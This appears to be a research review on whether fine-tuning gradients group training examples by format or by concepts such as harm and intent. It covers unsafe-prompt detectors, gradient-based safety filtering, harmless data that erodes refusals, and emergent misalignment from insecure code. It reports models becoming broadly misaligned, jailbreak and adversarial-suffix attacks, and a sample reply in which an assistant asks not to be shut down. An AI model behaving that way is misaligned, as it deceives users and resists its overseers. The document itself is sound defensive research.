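During fine-tuning, how much a step on a single example from dataset A affects a single example from B depends on the raw value, which is 0.08 on average. In a large batch from A, the noise mostly cancels, and the cosine between the average gradients of the two datasets approaches 0.4.

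As a reference for zero, the researchers used the 280 pairs of datasets that share neither a benchmark nor a format class. These had a mean of −0.001, a standard deviation of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.03, so Kim and colleagues treat anything within ±0.02 as no similarity. The results were:

| What the two datasets share | Number of pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Format class, but not benchmark | 210 | about 0.4 |
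| Benchmark, but not format class | 70 | about 0.0 |
| Neither | 280 | −0.001 |

A math question and a trivia question thus have similar gradients if both offer four options, but two sets of math questions have unrelated gradients if one set asks for an option and the other for a judgment. Similarity was high throughout a class, including between questions with options labeled A–D and W–Z, so the gradients reflect something more general than particular answer tokens, perhaps the operation of picking from a list.

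The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten points in Pythia's pretraining, at ten points in the pretraining of the open model OLMo (from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens of text), and at each stage of OLMo's later tuning. Grouping by format therefore does not come from instruction tuning or safety training.

Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS had selected, which Xia and colleagues had published. They sorted these and the full pool of 270,679 examples by answer format, using simple rules that matched a human's labels on 27 of 30 examples. For MMLU, letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the pool. For BBH, written reasoning was 2.4 times as common, and for TydiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The BBH figure falls to 1.7 under a broader definition of written reasoning.

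Content may have affected the selection more than these ratios suggest. Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, or about 2,400 examples, and LESS selected 13,533 examples for each target. It could have selected every letter answer, but a ratio of 3.7 means that it selected less than a fifth of them. For MMLU, long answers' share of the selected examples was only a fifth of their share of the pool. Format clearly affected the ranking, but something else determined which letter answers were selected, and we can't tell from the ratios whether that was the reasoning, the topic or the wording.

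Kim and colleagues do not dispute that LESS improves benchmark scores, and they point out that examples in the right format often help. They also mention that an earlier search for data resembling harmful examples returned lists and math questions. That result is more worrying for safety.

### Shared words in earlier studies

Researchers had found surface effects in gradients before chat assistants were common. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) studied gradients for the word embeddings, the table that holds one vector for each word. An input produces a gradient for a word's vector only if it contains that word, so the inner product of two inputs' gradients is a sum over the words they share, which looks like crude word matching.

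But the gradient for each word passes back through all the layers above, so it also depends on context. Yeh and colleagues illustrated this with the word "not" in a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. In one example, "I do not like him" follows from the statement that he is very annoying. In another, "I do not like to read" follows from the statement that reading is very boring. The similarity for "not" between these two examples is 0.34. A third example pairs the statement that reading is boring with "I do not hate burying myself in books". Its similarity with the first example is −0.12, because the trained answer is now "contradiction". In a fourth, "not" appears only in the phrase "not only", and the similarity is −0.05.

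A shared word therefore contributed little to the similarity unless it had a similar role in both examples, and the sign of its contribution depended on the trained answer. Start and end markers appear in every input, so the method could detect some similarity between sentences that share no other words, but in a test on toxic comments, using only those markers worked much worse than using all the words.

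Translation allows a cleaner comparison because the input and the output are separate texts. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, started from a German sentence with the translation "Volkswagen gets off lightly." When they kept the English and replaced the German with an unrelated sentence, the gradient similarity to the original pair was 0.15 and 0.24 in two cases. When they kept the German and replaced the English, it was about −0.02 and −0.01. Gradient similarity depended mostly on the English output, even when that output was a nonsensical translation of the German input.

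Lam and colleagues also found a way to reduce the problem. They planted errors in the training data, such as translating "August" as "January", and used gradient similarity to search for the planted examples. When they searched with the gradient of a wrong translation, only 50% of the top 1% of matches contained the planted error. They then subtracted the gradient of the same translation with the error corrected. This largely canceled the contribution of the rest of the sentence, and the share rose to 99%.

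Another experiment added 176,004 pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source. When the search started from a sentence that the model had wrongly copied, 99% of the top tenth of matches were copied pairs, although these made up only 37% of the examples searched and used different words from that sentence. Any text can be copied, so gradients can group examples by what the model does with its input as well as by vocabulary. Unlike consent, though, copying is easy to recognize from the form of a pair alone.

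### Abstract links to pretraining text

Two studies of larger models seem to support the concept reading. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the pretraining texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top twenty texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but were little related to it in meaning. One was a news story about a government that had no right to "continue existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts included a scene with the computer Hal from a science fiction novel and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. These texts shared few words with the reply, but they shared its theme of wanting to stay alive.

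*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers. Documents that helped a model calculate one slope tended to help it calculate other slopes. Factual questions showed no such overlap. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions in a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% in a 35-billion-parameter one, but almost never for mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues inferred that the models learn procedures, such as how to apply a formula, from many documents and do not just retrieve answers.

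Neither study contradicts Kim and colleagues, since both measured how pretraining documents influenced a model's outputs and did not compare fine-tuning examples with one another. A novel or a web page has no answer format such as "A" or "True". Both studies also used influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a document had more weight in training. Influence functions take the inner product of two gradients after dividing out the curvature of the loss, which tends to be high in directions where many training examples have large gradients.

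In an invented case with two directions, format and content, two examples with the same format but opposite content have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their plain inner product is 9 − 1 = 8, close to the 10 they would have with the same content, because the shared format contributes 9 in both cases. If the curvature is 9 along the format direction and 1 along the content direction, dividing each term by its curvature gives a corrected value of 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, against 2 for the same content. A short run of plain gradient descent doesn't make this correction. When Ruis and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples and retrained a model, accuracy dropped more if they chose the examples by corrected influence than by gradient similarity.

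Even with the correction, the results depended unexpectedly on form. Grosse and colleagues found that a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query. A shared theme is also a person's description of what two texts have in common, and it may not be what caused the influence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a given property from the training data, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test cases that only the original model got right. The removed sentences should have been responsible for the original model's success on those cases, so the researchers checked whether such sentences ranked as the most influential. They used small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

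On average, influential sentences tended to have the property, but success varied widely. For the grammar of phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had it. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a plain word search found them perfectly. For facts, the maximum was 35%. When a model had learned that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the top sentences usually mentioned Paris or France but not both. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two and 19% mentioned both. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested.

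For their main results, Sindlinger and colleagues also used subtraction, ranking training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an almost identical incorrect one. For reflexives and words like "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training data. Similarly, if training examples are ranked by how close their gradients are to that of a case about consent, the order might depend on the word "patient" rather than on consent.

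### How far the format result reaches

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on gradients between fine-tuning examples, and it favors the surface reading. But their questions were all about facts, math, science and code, so no moral feature varied. None of the seven formats was ordinary prose, which is how an assistant usually asks for permission or refuses. Changing the format class also changes the task. The model judges a proposed answer in the true-or-false version of a trivia question, chooses among answers in the four-option version, and produces the answer itself in the JSON version. These differences may explain part of the missing similarity.

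This could still matter to the company with the file assistant. Software often passes commands in JSON, so the assistant might ask about files in a sentence but have to use a structured command to request confirmation from the hospital's records system. The format result is a reason to directly test the change from sentences to structured commands.

The statistic also cannot detect a feature that varies within each dataset and pushes in opposite directions, because it measures whether two datasets have a common average direction. In the invented kernel, two situations gain 0.05 if their stakes match and lose 0.05 if they don't. If two datasets each contain 32 high-stakes and 32 low-stakes examples, 2,048 of the 4,096 pairs match and 2,048 do not, so stakes contribute zero to the average. Yet that component was enough to make the habit of asking transfer to a new topic once the training examples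 came in matched pairs. The correction for noise does not help, because it treats everything that differs among a dataset's examples as noise, including their stakes. Only averaging the matching and non-matching pairs separately would show the effect of stakes.

The effect of model size is also unclear. Grosse and colleagues saw shared themes at 52 billion parameters but not at 810 million. Kim and colleagues did not see the format effect weaken between 1 and 13 billion parameters, but they did not test larger models.

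### Controlling the answer

A researcher who wants to know whether gradients track stakes or consent should hold the answer text fixed or cross it with the content. Holding it fixed means pairing every situation, whether the stakes are high or low, with the same response, such as "Do you want me to go ahead?" The shared response will make even unrelated situations look similar, so the researcher should check whether similarity rises further when the stakes match. Either way, the researcher also has to cross the topic and style of the situations with stakes, because controlling the answer does not control for topic or style.

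Subtraction can remove much of what remains. In the earlier example with "Ask", "Act" and "Refuse", subtracting the error signal for "Act" from the one for "Ask" gives (−1, 1, 0). This cancels the model's probabilities and leaves only the choice between asking and acting. A researcher can compute this difference for the file case and the medication case, using the same two words in both, and compare the resulting gradients.

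## Testing whether gradients group harmful requests together

The best-known evidence that gradients reflect harm comes from *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a detector for unsafe prompts. It pairs every prompt with the same one-word reply, "Sure". In a safety-trained model, the gradients for unsafe prompts pointed in similar directions on some of the parameters, while the gradients for safe prompts did not. If harm itself causes that similarity, the result supports the concept reading.

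### How GradSafe works

The detector, also called GradSafe, needs only four example prompts, two unsafe and two safe. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other is a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that asks for a pornographic story. The safe prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

Xie and colleagues computed the gradient of Llama-2-7B-Chat's loss on the response "Sure" for each prompt. They split the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns, producing about 2.5 million slices. For each slice, they averaged the gradients from the two unsafe prompts to get a reference, then computed the cosine similarity between this reference and each prompt's gradient. They kept the slice if the average similarity was more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones. About 12% of rows and 4% of columns met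 this threshold. They scored each new prompt by its gradient's average cosine similarity to the reference across the slices they kept.

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 means the safe prompts' gradients point away from the reference on average. The selection therefore guarantees clear separation of the four example prompts, but not of any others.

The researchers tested GradSafe on other prompts from two benchmarks. ToxicChat has 5,083 test prompts from real users, of which 366 are unsafe. XSTest, which is designed to catch models that refuse too much, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of unsafe prompts for a random one (0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest). GradSafe scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest.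 Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to detect unsafe text, scored 0.635 and 0.889.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter, so for the kernel account, the similarity of whole gradients matters more than that of selected slices. Without the selection, GradSafe's score on ToxicChat fell to 0.633, still far above 0.07. So in this model, the gradient on "Sure" contains information about which prompts are unsafe.

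### Later detectors

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* that GradSafe suffers from "directional bias", because the cosine similarity of two gradients is high only if their entries tend to have the same signs. Their detector, GradCoo, drops the signs, rescales the gradient of each part of the model, and compares a new prompt with both safe and unsafe references. It scored 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest. When they kept the signs, the XSTest score fell to 0.575. Part of that drop may come from the formula, which divides the similarity to the unsafe reference by the sum of the similarities to the safe and unsafe references. With signs, that sum can be close to zero.

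Dropping the signs may improve a detector, but it makes the similarity less relevant to fine-tuning. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero, so in the kernel regime a step on one example leaves the model's output on the other unchanged. Without signs, the two gradients are identical. GradCoo's success suggests that the model's responses to unsafe prompts depend on the same parameters, but not that training on one prompt would change the response to another.

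Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, added a second reply, "Sorry", and flagged a prompt only if its gradients were close to the unsafe reference for both replies. Their precision and recall figures imply that their method wrongly flagged 15 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while GradSafe wrongly flagged 32. Their method caught 182 of the 200 unsafe prompts, and GradSafe caught 190.

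GradSafe flagged a question about how to whittle a knife, but not the same question when the user added that the knife was for killing a sister. It therefore ranked this contrast pair in the opposite order from the one that harm would predict. It also missed a request for help hiding a camera in a sister's room, where the main problem is the lack of consent. The method with two replies caught both harmful requests but still flagged the innocent knife question. These are a few selected examples, so they cannot show how common such errors are.

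GradSafe's accuracy also depends heavily on which harmless prompts it must distinguish from unsafe ones. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied it to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured the probability that an unsafe conversation scores higher than a harmless one, which would be 0.5 with random guessing. It was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic chats about subjects like cooking and travel, and 0.76 when they came from real users. A threshold that flagged 9% of the harmless synthetic chats flagged 91% of the harmless real ones. With another safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability was only 0.55 to 0.59.

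Real users discuss sensitive subjects for innocent reasons, and they write less neatly than a model does. The 0.98 may reflect the difference between sensitive and everyday topics more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Topic explains less of the original XSTest result, because the harmless prompts there are designed to resemble the unsafe ones.

### Harm or the habit of refusing

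Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been trained to refuse unsafe requests, and this refusal training alone could make the gradients of those requests similar. Suppose the model always starts its reply to an unsafe prompt with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". For a safe prompt, it gives the first token a probability of 0.2 of being "Sure" and 0.8 of being "Here". With "Sure" as the target, the error signal for the tokens ("Sure", "I", "Here") is (−1, 1, 0) for every unsafe prompt and (−0.8, 0, 0.8) for the safe one. The cosine between the error signals of two unsafe prompts is then 1, whatever the prompts are about, and the cosine between an unsafe and a safe prompt is 0.5.

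A harmless prompt that the model wrongly refuses would produce the same error signal as an unsafe one. On this explanation, gradients group prompts by whether the model is likely to refuse them, and harm affects the grouping only because earlier safety training linked it to refusal.

Repeating the measurement on the base model tests this explanation. When Xie and colleagues did so with pretrained Llama-2, GradSafe's score on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. They concluded that the method depends on safety training, because learning to say "Sure" to an unsafe prompt would undo that training.

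This is the paper's most important result for deciding between the two readings. On the concept reading, the grouping comes largely from pretraining, so much of it should already exist in the base model, but little of it did. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a base model has not learned to treat a prompt as a request to be answered. "Sure" may be an equally strange continuation of every prompt, and the gradient may mostly reflect that. A fairer test would first show the base model a few sample exchanges, to make some kind of answer likely. And 0.574 is still above the 0.44 of a random ranking, although shared words might explain the difference.

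The choice of reply also matters in a way that fits the refusal explanation. On XSTest, "I'm Sorry" scored 0.914, almost as high as "Sure", but "I" alone scored only 0.687. Xie and colleagues treated "I" as a neutral reply, but *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that it was Llama-2-7B-Chat's most likely first word for every harmful prompt tested. If the model already gives "I" a high probability, training on it produces hardly any error, so the gradient is small and its direction may be mostly noise.

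But the model's gradients distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones better than its refusals did. The results of Chiniya and colleagues, averaged over several model families, imply that models answering normally refused about 115 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while GradSafe flagged only 32. GradSafe would have flagged more of them if the gradients only separated prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. The gradients might instead reflect how strongly the model tends to refuse, if the models were less certain about refusing the harmless prompts than the harmful ones.

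*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) controlled for the reply by pairing both 200 harmful prompts and a set of benign prompts with refusals from the same pool, instead of with "Sure". It then measured how much of the gradients' total squared length lay along their ten strongest directions. The shared refusals explained part of this concentration, but some remained specific to harmful prompts even after subtracting the average gradient.

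Something about the harmful prompts therefore affects the gradients beyond the text of the reply. It could be harm, but it could also be the refusal habit again, because the same refusal text is likely after a harmful prompt and unlikely after a benign one. The harmful prompts may also have covered a narrower range of topics.

Hu and colleagues deliberately used the refusal habit to filter fine-tuning data. Their filter scores each example by how far one training step on it would shift the first word of a safety-trained model's reply to a harmful prompt from "I" toward "Sure". When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary dialogue-summary examples and 100 harmful examples, the model failed to refuse 98% of harmful test requests. Filtering the data first reduced this to 1%.

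The scores depended little on which harmful prompt the researchers used to compute them. Scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others, which is what a general habit of refusing would produce. The filter also detected more than the word "Sure" in the training data, since it still reduced the failure rate from 100% to 7% when the researchers rewrote every harmful reply to begin with "I can help with this".

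However, the filter stopped working when the scores came from a model already fine-tuned on harmful data. As that model's safety training wore off, the difference in scores between harmful and benign examples disappeared. A model that already complies also has less to learn from harmful examples, so their gradients may have shrunk. But if the scores had measured harm as the model learned it in pretraining, a short run of fine-tuning probably would not have erased the difference.

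Researchers could separate the two explanations within a safety-trained model by collecting harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, matched for topic and wording. The gradients for refused harmful requests will be close to those for the answered harmful requests if gradients follow harm, and to those for the wrongly refused harmless requests if gradients follow refusal.

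### Harmless examples that weaken safety

The detectors compare prompts, and most of these studies didn't train a model on the examples they scored. Research on training data is more relevant to the company's problem because it also shows how training changes a model's behavior.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradients to choose 100 harmless examples from a general instruction dataset. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 66.5% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The chosen examples were mostly lists, bullet points and math questions.

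A bulleted list of harmless tips resembles harmful instructions in its layout and in answering the request directly, but it doesn't share their stakes or lack of consent. This result therefore fits the surface reading. It also shows that surface similarity can matter for safety, since the model's refusals weakened. A developer who found that gradients group examples by format could not dismiss this as a measurement flaw.

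But similarity to harmful examples was not a reliable guide by itself. When He and colleagues ranked the same dataset by this similarity alone, training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples did about as much damage as training on the 100 highest-ranked. The model gave harmful answers to 53.1% of requests with the lowest-ranked examples and 46.6% with the highest-ranked. The researchers suspect that the similarity did not capture other factors that affect safety.

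### Filtering a full dataset

In the most ambitious test so far, *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to remove training data. They grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset into clusters. They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of the nearest cluster of unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

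To save time, they took the gradients from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and only from its last four blocks of layers. They then fine-tuned four other models on SafeTulu and on three alternatives: the full dataset, a version with a random 20% removed, and a version without the 20% that an AI judge had rated least safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. The attack appends a string of tokens optimized against the model to each request.

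| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | AI judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Attack success was lowest with SafeTulu for every model, although for Llama 3.1 8B random removal alone accounts for 2.0 points of the 4.7-point drop. A second attack, which works through a conversation, also succeeded 3 to 7 points less often. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 4 points in either direction, so the drop in attack success did not come from refusing everything.

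Reddy and colleagues varied the amount of data removed only on Llama 3.2 1B. Attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as they removed up to 20% of the data, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%, slightly above the result for the full dataset. Some of the examples in the second 20% probably supported safety.

### What the filter removed

To find out what the removed examples had in common, Reddy and colleagues compared them with those the filter kept from the same part of Tulu 3. In a collection of math problems that a model solves by running Python code, the filter removed examples with error messages from failed runs at 1.7 times the collection's overall rate. In another collection, it removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.7 times the overall rate, but problems that use calculus to model something at half the overall rate. It also tended to remove word problems that consist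 of a chain of simple sums and to keep those that set up equations.

The researchers suggest that direct answers may strengthen a general habit of immediate compliance. Length does not fully explain the pattern, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 largest parts of the dataset.

In two multilingual collections, the filter also removed English examples at 1.5 and 1.7 times the overall rate. Reddy and colleagues found this surprising, because other researchers have reported that fine-tuning on other languages can weaken safety. This may simply be because the unsafe responses in SafeRLHF are in English, so English examples resemble them more.

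The filter also removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, about twice the rate for the whole dataset. Tulu 3 includes both to teach safe behavior, but they also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, so the percentages do not show how many refusals the filter removed. It did remove some, including one published example that plainly refuses a request about illegal pornography. But it kept a response that refused to help with a dogfight and then suggested legal activities with dogs.

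If gradient similarity mainly followed the stance of a reply, refusals should be among the examples least similar to unsafe responses. In the earlier one-token example, the opposite answers "Ask" and "Act" to the same prompt had a gradient similarity of about −0.90, but Reddy and colleagues scored whole documents. Suppose the word that determines the stance contributes −0.9 to the similarity between a refusal and an unsafe response, and 19 other words contribute 0.1 each because the topic and language are the same. The total is −0.9 + 1.9 = 1.0, so the refusal counts as similar to the unsafe response despite having the opposite stance.

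The removals are therefore easier to explain if similarity tracked topic, language and directness more than stance. The way the researchers measured similarity may partly account for this. The last blocks of a model are closest to its choice of words, and the researchers chose to use four blocks after tests with math questions, not safety data. Similarity might track stance more closely in a larger model or in earlier layers.

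The filter improved safety even though it also removed refusals, possibly because it removed far more direct, compliant answers. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning follows the same surface similarities as the filter. If training on a blunt answer in English makes other blunt answers in English more likely, including harmful ones, removing the blunt answers will improve safety even though nothing in the score represents harm.

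Reddy and colleagues also tested an older gradient filter that should track stance more closely, because it subtracts an example's similarity to safe responses from its similarity to unsafe ones. It did worse than SafeTulu on all four models, with attack success of 46.3%, 35.3%, 49.0% and 9.3%, in the order of the table. This suggests that the surface features in the score were useful, although the two filters differed in other ways, such as the use of clusters.

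Reddy and colleagues stress that the patterns in the removed data are only suggestive, because they are correlations and may not be what affected safety. They propose removing only the examples with failed Python runs and training again. A similar experiment could test the role of stance by putting the removed refusals back into SafeTulu and retraining. If attacks then succeeded less often, the filter would have worked in spite of removing refusals. A higher success rate would mean that plain refusals had been part of the problem.

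## Testing whether gradients register intent when the text is the same

Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in topic and wording, so the gradients of harmful requests can be similar to each other for several reasons. Research on emergent misalignment offers a cleaner comparison between two sets of training examples that contain the same answers but differ in why the user wants them.

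Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

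### The same code for a legitimate purpose

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational dataset, keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a purpose such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Betley's team suggested that the educational dataset doesn't cause broad misalignment because its answers can be explained without assuming malicious intent.

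The educational version changes consent as well as intent, because the user knows about the flaw and has asked for it. A gradient kernel that tracked either feature should separate the insecure examples from their educational counterparts, even though the code is identical.

The educational framing did not remove the problem completely. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational dataset still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure one. Dubiński and colleagues put ordinary test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this message and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the message. With GPT-4o, the effect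 nearly disappeared, at 0.3%.

Answer format mattered in a similar way. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt required answers to be written as Python strings. As the concept reading predicts, the bad behavior had spread far beyond code, to subjects like gender roles, but it appeared mainly in the format of the bad training examples, which is what the surface reading predicts.

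Topic could play the same role. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip. The harmless recipes probably canceled what the two kinds of recipe had in common, as the low-stakes partners did in the invented kernel, so the model's behavior came to depend on the presence of fish.

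Two gradients can also differ for reasons other than intent, even when the answers are identical. Suppose a model gives the token that creates a security flaw a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.6 after an educational request for vulnerable code. The error on that token is −0.95 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, so the flaw contributes less than half as much to the educational gradient. The model has to understand the request to expect the flaw, but it doesn't have to represent anyone's intentions as good or bad.

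### Insecure code and later harmful answers

Reddy and colleagues, who used gradients to build the filtered dataset SafeTulu, first tested their method on emergent misalignment. They took versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to coding and kept the answers that an AI reviewer judged clearly misaligned.

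They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by their average gradient similarity to these harmful answers, using only the last four blocks of layers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, which is 0.5 if the score does not distinguish them.

| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
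|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

With this many examples, random sampling would move a score by only about 0.005, so all four results reflect some real difference between the two sets of code. But for Mistral before fine-tuning, the difference was in the wrong direction, since secure code was slightly more similar to the harmful answers than insecure code was.

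Reddy and colleagues also swapped the harmful answers between the two fine-tuned models. With Mistral's gradients and Qwen's answers, the score stayed high at 0.832. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, it fell to 0.247, meaning secure code scored higher in three quarters of comparisons. A measure of harm should not reverse when one set of harmful answers replaces another, so in Qwen the score must have depended heavily on other features of the answers. Before fine-tuning, both scores with swapped answers were close to chance, at 0.502 and 0.535.

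Model size did not explain much either. In Qwen2.5-Coder models without the insecure fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion. It then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

The secure and insecure examples have the same requests but different answers, so a consistent difference in coding style could affect the scores. For instance, secure code might be longer because it includes more checks. Comparing with harmful answers alone is also a problem, because much of a harmful answer's gradient comes from features that a harmless answer would share.

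### Subtracting an aligned answer

Suppose a training step on insecure code has a similarity of 0.30 with a misaligned answer to some question and 0.28 with an aligned answer to the same question. For a step on secure code, the similarities are 0.32 and 0.33. The step on secure code moves the model slightly toward good behavior, because it favors the aligned answer over the misaligned one, but it looks more dangerous than the step on insecure code if we compare only their similarities with the misaligned answer (0.32 against 0.30). Subtracting each step's similarity with the aligned answer gives 0.02 for insecure code and −0.01 for secure code, which correctly ranks insecure code as more dangerous.

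In general, the margin for a question is

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

and a small training step changes it by approximately

⟨∇ log p(misaligned answer), step⟩ − ⟨∇ log p(aligned answer), step⟩

If both answers are in English, about the same length and on the same topic, then language, length and topic contribute about equally to both terms and cancel. The subtraction does not remove features that correlate with misalignment. For example, if misaligned answers tend to be blunter, bluntness still affects the result.

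In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured this margin in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using 195 pairs of answers, grouped by prompt into 75 clusters. The two answers in each pair were similar in length, and both came from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would also have measured the difference in style between the original and fine-tuned models.

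For the training step, Nadaf used the first update the Adam optimizer would make on 64 examples. This update depends only on the sign of each derivative, as in the kernel Malladi and colleagues derived. The table gives the update's average cosine similarity with the gradient of the margin. A positive value means the update makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

| Training examples | Cosine with the margin gradient |
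|---|---|
| Insecure answers paired with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
| Ordinary, well-behaved chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

In 69% of the clusters, insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers harder than its educational counterpart did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. Ordinary chat pushed harder than either, so the size of the push is almost no help in telling whether the training data is bad. Nadaf could not establish why every kind of real text pushed in the same direction.

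Comparing insecure code with its educational version removes this common push, because Nadaf measured both steps against the same pairs of answers. The code is also the same, so the remaining difference comes from the requests. Another experiment suggests that the meaning of the requests matters more than their extra words. When Nadaf preceded the bad examples with a framing that made the bad behavior unsurprising, the push toward misalignment fell by slightly more than the gap between the insecure and educational datasets. Scrambled text of the same length had about a tenth of the effect.

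This is the most direct evidence so far that gradients at the start of fine-tuning respond to something like intent. It comes from one author and one model, and Nadaf measured the effect of the added framing only on the first step.

### What the first step predicted

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset three times and measured the margin at six points up to step 375. The margin rose more during training in clusters where the first step had a larger push, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The slope of this relationship was about the same at steps 20 and 375.

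These correlations show which questions have answers that change easily under fine-tuning, but not which dataset changes them. The first step on insecure code predicted the effects of educational training nearly as well as those of insecure training, and the reverse was also true. If almost any fine-tuning makes the answers to some questions more or less likely, the correlation will be high even when the kernel contains no information about intent.

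Predicting the outcome at step 375 from the first step is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change had happened by step 20. With the insecure code dataset, the margin had risen by an average of 37.4 nats at step 20 and 39.5 at step 375. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) With the educational dataset, it had risen by 34.5 and 35.0 nats at the same steps. The gap between the datasets grew from 2.9 to 4.5 nats, in the direction predicted from the first step.

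Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activations on the questions alone, taken before the narrow fine-tuning, can predict which questions it will answer badly afterward. This worked with both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. Part of the variation in emergent misalignment across questions therefore exists before the model is trained on any bad examples, and a gradient measurement can detect that part without detecting intent.

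The model's written answers did not show the expected difference between the datasets and, if anything, showed the opposite of what Betley's team reported. Nadaf collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned model and had another model judge them. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

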